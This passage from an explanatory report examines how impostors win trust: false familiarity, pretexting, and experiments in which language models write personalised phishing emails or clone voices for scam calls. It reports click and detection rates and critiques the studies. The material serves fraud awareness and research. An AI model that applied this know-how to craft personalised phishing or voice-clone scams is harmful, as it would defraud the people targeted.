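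The university's article also warns that a phone scammer could imitate a loved one. That danger is real, but it involves the recognised-voice heuristic, which Hyun's team did not test. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a mother in California who wired $5,400 after a caller played what seemed to be a recording of her kidnapped daughter. She believed it because it sounded like her daughter. Whether people can detect such clones is a separate question. In the same article, Hyun says that similarity to the listener's own voice matters most when listeners have nothing else to judge a speaker by, and that too close a match might seem creepy.

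### How far does this carry over to fraud?

None of these experiments involved an impostor asking for money, and there are good reasons to expect false familiarity to have less effect when the stakes are high. A shared birthday persuaded people to read an essay, but a familiar-sounding name would probably not have persuaded the Irvine students to give up their Social Security numbers.

Even so, false familiarity could help an impostor without persuading the target of anything. An unknown name on a request for money might end the truth default. If the name seems familiar, the target has one less reason to pause. This is an inference from two separate bodies of research, and testing it would require mock frauds in which only some targets had come across the name beforehand.

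If the inference is right, several predictions follow about cheap, repeated and tailored contact:

- Contact that people barely notice should make them more vulnerable than contact they remember. Someone who remembers that a name came from an unsolicited email has a reason to distrust it, like the students who remembered the list.
- People should be more vulnerable some days after the first contact than immediately afterwards, and more vulnerable when they are busy.
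- A shared name or a similar voice should matter most for small requests, and when the target knows little else about the person asking.
- Asking "where do I know this person from?" should protect people better than a general resolve to be careful. It will not help someone who invents a plausible answer, as Ruth did when she supposed that she and Dana had met.

AI matters here mainly because it changes which small effects are worth exploiting. In the DonorsChoose experiment, a shared surname produced about 230 extra clicks for every 10,000 emails. If a person spent five minutes finding each match and writing the email, each extra click would take more than three and a half hours of work. Few fraudsters would bother, particularly as most people who click never pay. Software that does the same work for a fraction of a cent per message could make even an effect this small profitable.

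## Do personal details make an impostor more believable?

A sender who knows what the recipient is working on, and with whom, seems more likely to be a colleague or a client. A shared surname may catch the recipient's eye, but it doesn't suggest that kind of connection. This shared-knowledge heuristic worked well while outsiders had to make an effort to collect such details. A web search now turns up many of them, and an AI language model can both find them and work them into a message.

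Most of the evidence comes from phishing, in which an impostor sends a message to get the recipient to open a link or give up a password. In generic phishing the same message goes to many people, while in spear phishing the impostor writes each message for one recipient, usually with some personalisation. Researchers mostly measure success by the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message.

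### Four digits and a phone number

Impostors exploited shared knowledge long before they had AI. In 2006 the public learned how contractors for Hewlett-Packard, the US computer maker, had tried to find out who was leaking the company's boardroom discussions to the press. To learn whom the suspects had been phoning, the contractors contacted phone companies and posed as the suspects. Posing as a customer to obtain their records is called pretexting. According to IT Jungle (2006), the contractors spied on all seven board members, at least nine journalists, two employees and some of the suspects' relatives.

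They typically needed only a customer's name, phone number and last four Social Security digits, according to the legal website FindLaw. Hewlett-Packard itself had supplied some of the Social Security numbers, IT Jungle reported. The automated calls to Arizona State University staff also asked for the last four digits.

The impostor who targeted one director, Tom Perkins, did not even have to talk to anyone. In a letter seen by Wired News (2006), AT&T told Perkins that someone had used the last four digits of his Social Security number to open an online billing account for his home phone number. That person could then look up his recent local calls. Fortune's *H-P charges beset with hurdles* (2006) reports that a subcontractor who faced charges in the affair had allegedly typed the phone number and the four digits into a web page.

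The phone companies had turned a trust heuristic into an official check by treating anyone who knew the digits as the customer. But employers and banks also have those digits, so knowing them is poor evidence of who someone is. A prepared impostor was almost certain to pass, so by Fearon's formula the check was hardly ever worth doing.

Pretexting was widespread. In *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), a hearing record, the chairman of a US House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that had spent eight months looking into pretexting said that investigators, identity thieves and the national news media all used it. Fifteen states banned it in 2006, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Senate Passes Federal Legislation Criminalizing Pretexting* (2006). A ban makes posing as a customer riskier, but it doesn't make four digits better proof of identity.

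### A message from a friend

In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested what an impostor can gain from knowing who someone's friends are. They gathered friendships that Indiana University students had made public on social networking sites, then emailed 487 of the students in the name of a friend. Another 94 students got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. Nobody had warned the students.

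The link led to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, though its address was clearly not the university's. The researchers checked each password against the university's system without storing it, so they could count working passwords as well as clicks. Of the students who seemed to hear from a friend, 349 (72%) gave a working password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who heard from a stranger.

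The email contained nothing personal, only "hey, check this out!" above the link, according to the security writer Schneier in *Phishing Studies*. The friend's name was enough to make students overlook the strange web address. After they entered their details, the site displayed a message claiming that it was overloaded and asking them to try later. Some students came back more than 80 times.

The researchers had found the students' friendships on public web pages, but many students could not work out how they knew. Some were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, and others assumed the researchers had seen their address books. The students had assumed that only a friend would know who their friends were, so the cue seemed much harder to fake than it was.

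The impostor used personal knowledge only to choose the sender, and the message then relied on a trusted channel because it appeared to come from a friend's address. The 72% therefore doesn't measure the effect of personal details in general. Jagatic and colleagues note that digitally signed email would have made this forgery harder. They also chose students who had revealed a lot about themselves online, who may have been more trusting than other students.

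### Does AI personalisation triple the click rate?

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues put personal details in the message itself. Their experiment covered 7,741 staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. All had been told that a phishing exercise was coming. Each person then received one email of one of four kinds.

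| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The personalised emails used information about the recipient from a web search. Most offered something from university life, such as a conference invitation or a research collaboration. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, at a cost of about three cents per email.

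The 10.0% click rate for AI-personalised emails is a share of the 3,310 emails the researchers sent, while the other three figures are shares of the emails that arrived. The comparable rate for AI-personalised emails, as a share of those that arrived, was 10.4%.

The way the researchers assigned people to groups matters much more. A web search found public information about 4,010 of the staff. It found nothing about the other 3,731, so the researchers couldn't personalise their emails and sent them all generic ones. Of the generic emails that arrived, 85% went to people with no public information, while every personalised email went to someone who had some. The headline comparison between the two kinds of email is therefore partly a comparison between people with and without public information.

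Staff with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails, compared with 3.6% for staff without it, even though both groups got the same email. The difference is probably not due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Some of the addresses with no trace online may have belonged to people who seldom read their email.

The researchers randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive generic emails, which makes a fair comparison possible. The table below combines the results for the two generic emails and groups people by the length of the profile the AI wrote about them, as a measure of how much public information there was.

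| Public information about the recipient | Clicked on an AI-personalised email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Middling | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Most | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |

Among comparable people, then, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, a gain too large to put down to chance but well short of a tripling. The size of the gain depends on which generic email is the baseline. Staff clicked on the personalised emails 2.1 times as often as on the generic one written by a person, which 4.9% of them clicked on, but only 1.5 times as often as on the generic one written by AI, which 6.8% clicked on. Chance could just about explain the second difference.

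Even the fair comparison does not isolate the personal details, because the pretext changed too. The person's generic email was a password-reset notice, much like ones the university had used in earlier training, and the AI's was an invitation to a staff survey. A conference invitation might attract more clicks than either, even without personal details. In the Arizona State phone calls, changing the pretext alone made a far larger difference than anything in this experiment. A cleaner test would send everyone a conference invitation and vary only whether it mentioned the recipient's work.

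### Why did the people with the most online click least?

Staff with the most public information clicked on personalised emails half as often as other staff, and personalisation made almost no difference for them. This is the opposite of what you would expect from the usual advice to hide personal information.

Czybik and colleagues blame the AI's writing. They compared the wording of the web material, the profiles the AI wrote from it and the finished emails. When the AI had only a few facts, it tended to repeat them in short emails closely tied to the recipient, but when it had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and its emails drifted from the recipient's subject.

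Emails to the people with the most information did use less of the profile, but some of the differences are tiny. These emails typically reused 17% of the words in the profile, compared with 18% for everyone else. Seventy per cent of them shared few or none of the profile's main words, compared with 62% and 65% in the other two groups. Gaps of that size seem unlikely to halve the click rate by themselves.

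The recipients' habits may be part of the explanation. People with long online profiles are probably often senior researchers, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and may ignore most of them. They clicked on the generic emails about as often as their colleagues did, so they do not seem to have been more careful in general. But the generic emails were about a password and a survey, so clicks on them cannot show whether these people were tired of invitations.

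Which explanation is right affects how much a better model would help an impostor. Phi-4, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, wrote the personalised emails. The leading models of late 2026 are much better at picking out what matters in a long document. If clumsy writing protected the best-documented staff, that protection has probably gone. If those staff were used to ignoring invitations, a better model would still have to find a pretext they did not see every week.

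### Can AI match a skilled human?

In the Braunschweig experiment, the human got a clearly higher click rate than the AI. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people who had public information, spending five minutes reading about each one and two minutes writing. The researcher used the same kind of material as the AI, and 24 of the 99 people whose emails arrived clicked. With so few emails, the researcher's true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's 10.4%. This was only one expert, though, and another might have done better or worse.

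Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups. Of those sent an adapted spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before they were sent. The researchers conclude that AI now performs as well as human experts.

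The two experiments got different results partly because their human experts did different jobs. In Braunschweig, the expert wrote a separate email for each person. Heiding and colleagues wrote a single email for the whole human-expert group, offering a place on a research project broad enough to suit almost any field, and added each recipient's name. Their AI wrote about each recipient's own work. So individually tailored AI emails tied at 54% with a good group email from experts, which leaves open whether AI can match an expert who tailors every message.

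The AI was also much stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, wrote the emails, and the researchers judged that 71% of them needed no changes. Czybik's team chose small models that an impostor could run privately. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of people than the team's models had, so their 10.4% is a low estimate of what AI could do even then.

The volunteers were also easier to reach. They had signed up, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails, and had stated their university and field. They therefore had reason to expect emails about their work, and the AI could more easily find the right person. The Braunschweig staff had not signed up and had instructions to delete anything suspicious. These differences probably explain much of why the click rates were so much higher in the volunteer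 study, for both the human experts' emails and the AI's.

Finally, groups of about 25 people are too small to show that the experts and the AI did equally well. The true click rates for their emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The human figure is even less certain because a formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 human-expert emails turned the rest of the message into one long link. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

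Neither experiment compared a strong model with a person who tailored every email, so how they compare is unknown. Czybik and colleagues treat their expert's 24% as an upper limit for better models, but there is no reason a model couldn't beat one researcher who had seven minutes per email. A leading model from late 2026 would probably come closer to the expert's result than to Phi-4's. That is a guess based on how much models have improved, since nobody has repeated the Braunschweig experiment with one.

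### Which details help?

The experiments so far compared emails with personal details to emails without them. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how many details the AI had. In the study, 180 working adults in the US gave their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker, and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then wrote up to eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

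| What the AI knew | Average rating for convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the highest level of detail clearly increased people's willingness to open the link. The smaller rises at the two middle levels could be due to chance. A name and job title, usually the easiest details to find, may also be the least useful, perhaps because people are used to seeing them in mass mailings.

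Participants were most willing to open the link, at 47.3% of the time, when the email came from a named person who mentioned their real coworker. The figure was 31.0% for emails that appeared to come from a department or organisation. The AI did not pose as the coworker in any of the emails. Typically, someone the participant did not know mentioned the coworker, much as the caller in Ruth's case mentioned the finance director.

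The study cannot establish that the coworker's name caused this pattern. Francia and colleagues noticed the pattern afterwards, and all 300 of these emails were at the highest level of detail, so they also drew on the shared project. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in only about 12 of the other 58 emails at that level. GPT-4o had instructions to mention the coworker in those too. If it did, the name alone was not enough, and the kind of sender who used it also mattered. An experiment would have to vary the sender and the coworker separately to test this.

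All of these figures are stated intentions, and the participants knew that every email was a simulated phishing attempt. That probably explains why they said they would open the link in more than a third of their answers, a far higher share than the Braunschweig click rates. They seem to have been judging how plausible an email would be rather than deciding whether to act on it in a busy inbox. They had also supplied the details themselves a few minutes earlier, whereas a real impostor would have to discover the coworker and the project, and would sometimes get them wrong. The differences between the levels are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

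Personalisation also changed what people said they would do instead of opening the link. At every level of personalisation, about half of these answers were to investigate. But the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, then when one employee sees through a well-informed impostor, the others are less likely to hear about it.

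Personal details can make an email look safer even to someone who cannot tell whether they are true. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five AI models write phishing emails based on strangers' public Instagram posts. For ethical reasons, they did not send the emails to those strangers, but had 70 other people rate either a selection of them or real phishing emails from an industry database, along with some harmless office emails. On a suspiciousness scale from 1 to 5, the AI emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

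Personalisation cannot explain all of that gap, because the raters also found the AI emails better written. Among the AI emails, though, those that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious. Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails, but in only two of the ten least suspicious. Raters found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which scored 3.11. The harmless emails were real messages that strangers had written to one another, so they may have seemed odd out of context. The AI emails came from old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models would probably write more convincingly.

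### When details backfire

The raters of the Instagram emails could not spot a false detail, but the intended recipient usually can, which makes personalisation risky for an impostor. Francia and colleagues asked participants to explain what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or unconvincing. A third of the comments about personal details were negative.

The detail was often wrong. One email asked a participant to bring some lesson plans, and the participant objected, "I don't do lesson plans." Another mentioned an events team that its recipient's employer did not have. Other emails failed because they were vague, such as one that mentioned a conference without giving any specifics. But one participant was convinced by an email about "something I would be doing often in my job".

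Truth-default theory explains why a wrong detail can make an impostor less believable than no detail would. Mentioning lesson plans correctly in an email makes the request seem ordinary. But a sender who mentions them risks getting them wrong, which shows the recipient that the sender does not know what a real colleague would know.

Not every mistake has this effect. The formatting error in the volunteer study was obvious, but only one of its 11 recipients mentioned it afterwards. Real colleagues make formatting mistakes too, so a stray link does not contradict anything they know about the sender.

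Some people trust a message even when it contains an obvious factual mistake. In a further test at Indiana University, Jagatic and colleagues meant to send students a message that a friend appeared to have forwarded. A coding error instead sent each message to the student who was supposed to have written it, and addressed it to someone else. Of the 260 students who received one of these emails, 139 (53%) still gave their password. Many evidently did not read closely enough to notice the mistake. The rate was lower than the 72% for a correct message from a friend, although the two groups of students differed in other ways.

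AI makes some of these mistakes by mistaking one person for another or misreading their work. In the volunteer study, 4% of the profiles described the wrong person and another 8% contained too little useful information. Those errors should become rarer as models improve. They also matter less to an impostor who writes to thousands of people than to one who needs to fool a single finance clerk, because the first can still succeed if a few people notice.

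AI-assisted impostors may find it harder to avoid sending a request through the wrong channel. Of the 62 comments about the channel in Francia and colleagues' survey, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link. About three quarters of the comments about what the email asked for were also negative, and requests for a password or a check of login details aroused particular suspicion. An impostor may learn from a web search what someone works on, but seldom how their office normally shares files or changes a supplier's bank details.

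This helps explain why the impostor in Ruth's case would choose to phone. An email about new bank details might have seemed to her the wrong way to settle something so urgent. One survey participant doubted an email for that reason, saying that if the matter were real, "I would likely receive a call".

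## Can people still rely on a voice or face they know?

A call also lets an impostor use a voice the target knows. Ruth believed she was talking to Owen because the caller sounded human and sounded like Owen. These are separate judgements, though people often confuse them. People accept a bank's recorded menu even though it doesn't sound like a live person, and a stranger who dials Ruth's number by mistake sounds human but not like Owen. Ruth was wrong about who was speaking, so experiments that test whether people can identify a speaker are the most relevant to her case.

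### Does a clone sound like the same person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial speech service. They played 304 people pairs of recordings, mostly a few seconds long, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The recordings in each pair contained different words, and the researchers did not mention AI.

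| The two recordings | Pairs a typical (median) listener judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| One speaker, both real | 100% |
| One speaker, one real and one cloned | 83% |
| Two similar-sounding speakers, both real | 11% |

The last row shows roughly how often someone who sounds similar by chance would pass for another person. Cloning raised that from about one pair in nine to five in six. This slightly overstates the software's advantage, because the similar-sounding speakers were not attempting an impression, and a gifted mimic would presumably have done better. Some listeners did notice a difference, since only 27% of listeners accepted every clone as the same speaker, while 59% accepted every pair of real recordings.

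The listeners did not know the speakers and compared each voice with one they had heard a moment earlier. Ruth had to compare the caller with her memory of Owen, which was less fresh but drew on many conversations. The clones were also made about two years ago, so current ones would probably be mistaken for the real speaker more often.

### Does it sound human?

In a different task, Barrington and colleagues warned another 300 people about AI, played them examples, and asked them to classify single recordings as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly classified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

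British listeners did even worse in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty people heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, and judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. In a second experiment with 50 other people, the figures were 72% and 70%, and chance could explain the gap in both experiments.

The impression that a voice sounds human is weak evidence that it is real. If a voice is equally likely to be real or cloned and a listener judges it to be human, the chance that it is real rises from 50% to 63% on Barrington's figures, and to only 52% on the figures from Lavan's first experiment.

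The two teams may have got different results because they prepared the recordings differently. Lavan's team removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both real and cloned voices, which took away some possible clues. In the other study, every listener correctly classified six of the recordings. All six were real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "ums".

Hesitations in speech are not a reliable sign that a caller is human. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 Americans on the openings of 16 fraudulent calls, half with a human speaker and half with an AI voice. The AI voices were generic ones from the speech service Play.ht, not clones. The researchers put the same hesitations into both versions, and listeners took them as signs of a human. For six of the eight AI recordings, "human" was the most common answer.

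The listeners classified only 37.5% of the recordings correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would also average 37.5%, so the listeners probably did no worse than guessing. The nine listeners who had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme got 9.6 recordings wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

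Some listeners decided that a voice was artificial because they expected banks to use automated calls, so they had no reason to find such a call suspicious. Recognising an AI voice protects people only when they expected a human, as Ruth did.

### Are people starting to doubt real voices?

The largest listening study so far is an online game in which players hear one recording at a time, judge whether it is real or fake, and then learn the answer. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares 1,768 recent players with 472 who played a version of the game in 2021.

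| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech systems behind the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Fake recordings identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The results don't quite show that people have kept up with the technology, or that they have lost faith in real voices. The steady detection rate for fakes is an average over old and new systems. Players caught 75% or more of the fakes from some older designs but only 61% of those from commercial services, almost the same share as in Barrington's experiment. An impostor would have little reason to use the older systems.

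Müller and Choong call the fall in the other figure a "skepticism shift" and suggest that listeners increasingly distrust authentic speech. Lavan's experiments offer another explanation, which is that hearing better fakes may be enough to make people doubt real voices. When listeners heard real voices mixed with generic AI voices, which are easier to spot than clones, they judged 81% of the real voices to be human. Different listeners heard the same real recordings mixed with clones and judged 62% of them to be human. Both groups took the test on the same day, so a change in society's attitudes cannot explain the gap.

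The fakes in the 2026 game were more varied and often better than those in 2021, which could have had the same effect. Some of the real recordings also came from newer collections. So the game shows that people reject many real voices when they are listening for good fakes, but not that they have become more suspicious of ordinary calls.

That distinction matters because nearly all of Ruth's callers are genuine. If she judged them as accurately as the 2026 players judged recordings, she would wrongly doubt more than a third of her real colleagues. Listening more carefully is therefore a poor policy for someone who answers the phone all day.

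Practice helped the players slightly. They got 67% of recordings right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71% right. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Part of that gain may have come from better players continuing to play. Players who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills scored about four percentage points higher than the rest.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that older players were worse at detecting AI-generated voices in 2021, but that age made no meaningful difference in 2026. The newer result may not hold for the oldest targets of phone fraud, because the game attracted mainly younger people and the age analysis covered only players aged 18 to 49.

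### Does knowing someone well help?

Most of these listeners were judging strangers. Lavan's team expect that clones may be easier to catch when the listener knows the person well. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support, finding that the brain represents the voices of people we know personally in finer detail.

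Friends and strangers also judge cloned voices differently. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared their ratings of recordings and clones of the same speakers. Forty-seven of the speakers rated their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings, but people who knew the speaker found the clones no more trustworthy, competent or attractive, and sometimes less so.

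The friends had evidently noticed something, although the researchers asked for their impressions, not whether the voice was real. The advantage may not last. People rated a clone more highly the more it resembled the original speaker, so a better clone should give friends less to object to.

Studies that asked listeners to judge whether a voice was real have mostly used famous voices, and their results conflict. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 Spanish speakers on interviews with Spanish celebrities. Participants correctly classified 76.7% of recordings when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

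Familiarity with a speaker seemed to make people worse at spotting fake recordings in a preliminary study of 120 people by Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University. Writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, McVean reports that listeners identified 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump but around 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a YouTube presenter with a smaller following. One listener judged the words rather than the voice, calling the speaker an "idiot" and concluding that it must really be Trump. The study used only two speakers, though, so the gap could mean that the fakes of Trump were better.

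Most people have heard a celebrity's voice only in broadcasts, so it is a poor stand-in for the voice of a sister or a colleague. Barnekow and colleagues came closer by cloning the voice of a university professor whom their participants knew. The participants recognised the clone as artificial only 37% of the time, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. Participants could also answer "no idea", so they did not necessarily do worse than guessing.

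The test most like a real fraud is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025). In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a staged scam call that used the cloned voice and appeared to come from a trusted number. The researchers describe this combination as "highly persuasive". Participants thought the scam would work best if the caller claimed a family emergency, and they saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance.

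Seven calls are too few to estimate how often such a fraud would succeed. The calls also combined a familiar voice with a trusted number, so they don't isolate the effect of the voice. They do show that the fraud can fool someone who knows the impersonated person well.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people detect a cloned voice of someone close to them on the phone, although McVean plans tests with family and friends. For now, the most plausible reading is that knowing the speaker helps people much more when they are already listening for a fake. Someone who has just recognised a daughter's voice has no obvious reason to keep examining it.

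### Would people do what an AI caller asks?

A convincing fake voice helps an impostor only if the target acts on the call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 US adults how they would respond to a fraudulent call. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript. The pretexts were a problem with a payment card, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation and two family emergencies. The voices came from people and from six AI systems, including Gemini, ElevenLabs and one by the company Sesame.

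Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The share was highest, at 36%, for a call from a sister in distress, which used an ElevenLabs voice clone. The researchers had prepared the recordings in advance, so participants had to imagine that the voice was their own sister's. The 36% therefore doesn't measure the effect of a recognised voice, and participants were presumably responding to the story.

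Results for human callers support this. A person asking for a donation got 33%, nearly as much as the cloned sister, and a person acting out the other family emergency got 24%. The payment-card and Gmail pretexts did much worse, so the pretext made a large difference, as it did in the calls to Arizona State University staff.

Heiding and colleagues found that how persuasive participants considered the caller predicted compliance better than how human the voice seemed. This is less informative than it sounds because a person who intends to comply with a request has more or less said that it was persuasive, so the answers about persuasiveness and compliance partly measure the same thing.

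Participants in the study also doubted real voices. They identified 70% of the AI callers they heard as AI, but recognised only 24% to 46% of the human callers as human, depending on the pretext. Mostly, then, they were suspicious of everyone who made a dubious request. That does not mean they would be equally suspicious of a genuine call from a relative.

Experience with AI did not help people recognize AI callers. Across voice recordings and transcripts, people who never used AI identified 54% of the AI callers, while people who used it often identified 51%. Frequent users of voice assistants also did slightly worse than people who never used them.

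All these figures describe hypothetical compliance. The 16.5% also includes people who were unsure, some of whom would surely have hung up. Respondents were probably more compliant than they would be in real life because no money was at stake, but less compliant because a survey cannot make someone believe that their sister is in danger. For a family emergency, it is hard to say which effect is larger. The survey is therefore better for comparing pretexts than for predicting how many people would pay. Bhatti's study provides no evidence on compliance, because its recordings stopped before the caller asked for anything.

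### Are faces and video safer?

Barrington's team cite two studies in which participants could not distinguish AI-generated still portraits from photographs. In some later experiments, people judged AI faces to be human more often than real ones. Lavan's team looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it. More encouragingly, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants performed better than chance with both faces and voices. As the title suggests, someone who is good at spotting fake faces is not necessarily good at spotting fake voices.

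Most experiments of this kind test whether people can tell if a stranger's face is real. The results are relevant to invented personas, such as a supposed investor with a profile photograph, but they provide little evidence of how well people would spot a fake of someone they know.

Video helps people detect fakes, at least of well-known speakers. In a 2024 experiment by Groh and colleagues, participants who watched video told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy. They did worse with only the sound, and worse still with only the text. Fakes with a synthetic voice were also harder to detect than fakes with an actor's imitation, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*.

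Neil Kirk, a psychologist quoted in Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, argues that voice fraud is harder to catch than fake video because listeners can rely only on their hearing. Groh's results fit that view, but a review of 56 studies suggests the opposite. Müller and Choong report that the review put detection accuracy at 62% for sound and 55.5% for all media together. The figure for sound is uncertain because it rests on only eight results, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). The studies also used fakes of very different quality, so these averages may reflect the quality of the fakes more than people's ability to detect them.

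There is much less evidence on live video. The experiments above used photographs or finished recordings, whereas someone on a video call can react to the other person and ask for something unexpected. Fraudsters have used live video successfully, including in meetings with several fake colleagues, but a few successes do not show how often such attempts fail. An impostor who cannot produce a convincing face can blame a broken camera or make a phone call, leaving the target with only the voice to judge.

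### Why fear, a bad line and a short call help the impostor

Family-emergency calls are typically frightening, short and hard to hear clearly, and each of these conditions helps the impostor.

The available experiments do not support the theory that fear makes people listen less carefully. In a study by Gohsen's team, 30 people judged the voices of cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and the extra mental load did not generally make them less accurate. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The researchers tried to influence their emotions beforehand, with no overall effect. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech at rates below chance whatever their mood.

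Neither experiment produced anything close to the fear of a parent who hears a child crying for help, and both told people to look for fakes. Fear probably keeps people from even considering that a voice might be fake. They also dismiss differences from the voice they know, because they don't expect a terrified person to sound normal. Emotion can also make a voice more convincing. Bhatti's listeners tended to take expressive voices for human and flat voices for artificial, and they were often wrong about both.

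A listener who notices something odd in a voice can also blame the phone connection. Phones lose some of the detail in a voice, whereas most of the studies used clean recordings. Clones are also easier to understand in noise than the voices they copy, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026). PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports that this advantage also held for older listeners. Noise could therefore hide a clone's flaws while leaving the message understandable, although the noise study measured understanding and not detection over a phone line.

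A short call gives the target less to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington's team found that people were somewhat better at telling real voices from AI ones in longer recordings. They also seemed better with spontaneous speech, where typical accuracy was 77%, than with scripted speech, where it was 57%. The Spanish listeners showed a similar pattern, catching 71% of the fakes based on interviews and 51% of those based on audiobooks.

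Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. That could help someone who already wonders whether the voice is artificial. In their identity test, however, longer recordings made people more likely to answer "same person". A target who has no doubts may become more certain that the caller is who they claim to be, as Levine's "probing effect" would also predict. An impostor can also speak through software that changes only the sound of their voice, so the pauses and emotions come from a real person. The spontaneous speech in these experiments did not test this kind of impersonation.

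An impostor may not always need a cloned voice. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* describes a July 2026 call to an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, Germany. A supposed doctor told her that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and would go to prison unless the family paid €30,000 in bail. Then a second caller came on the line and claimed to be the woman's daughter. The police reported that the caller's voice was so similar to the real daughter's that the woman initially believed the story.

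Nobody knows whether that voice was a clone. A frightened person who has just been told she is about to hear her daughter may recognise her daughter in any voice of roughly the right age. The woman went to fetch the money, and on her way to Rostock she happened to meet her real grandson, who called the police.

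## Do authority, urgency and apparent agreement gain from AI?

In the Kühlungsborn call, the supposed daughter came on the line only after a supposed doctor had described the accident and demanded the bail. Anyone can easily claim a title or set a deadline, so AI does little to make either easier. It may help impostors more in faking agreement, because a convincing group used to require several people.

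### A title was enough

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would obey a stranger who claimed to be a doctor. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 night nurses at a psychiatric hospital, asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called astroten, and promised to sign for it later. The label gave the daily maximum as 10 mg. The researchers had invented both the drug and the doctor, the drug was not on the hospital's approved list, and official guidelines forbade giving it in these circumstances. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses would have given the dose.

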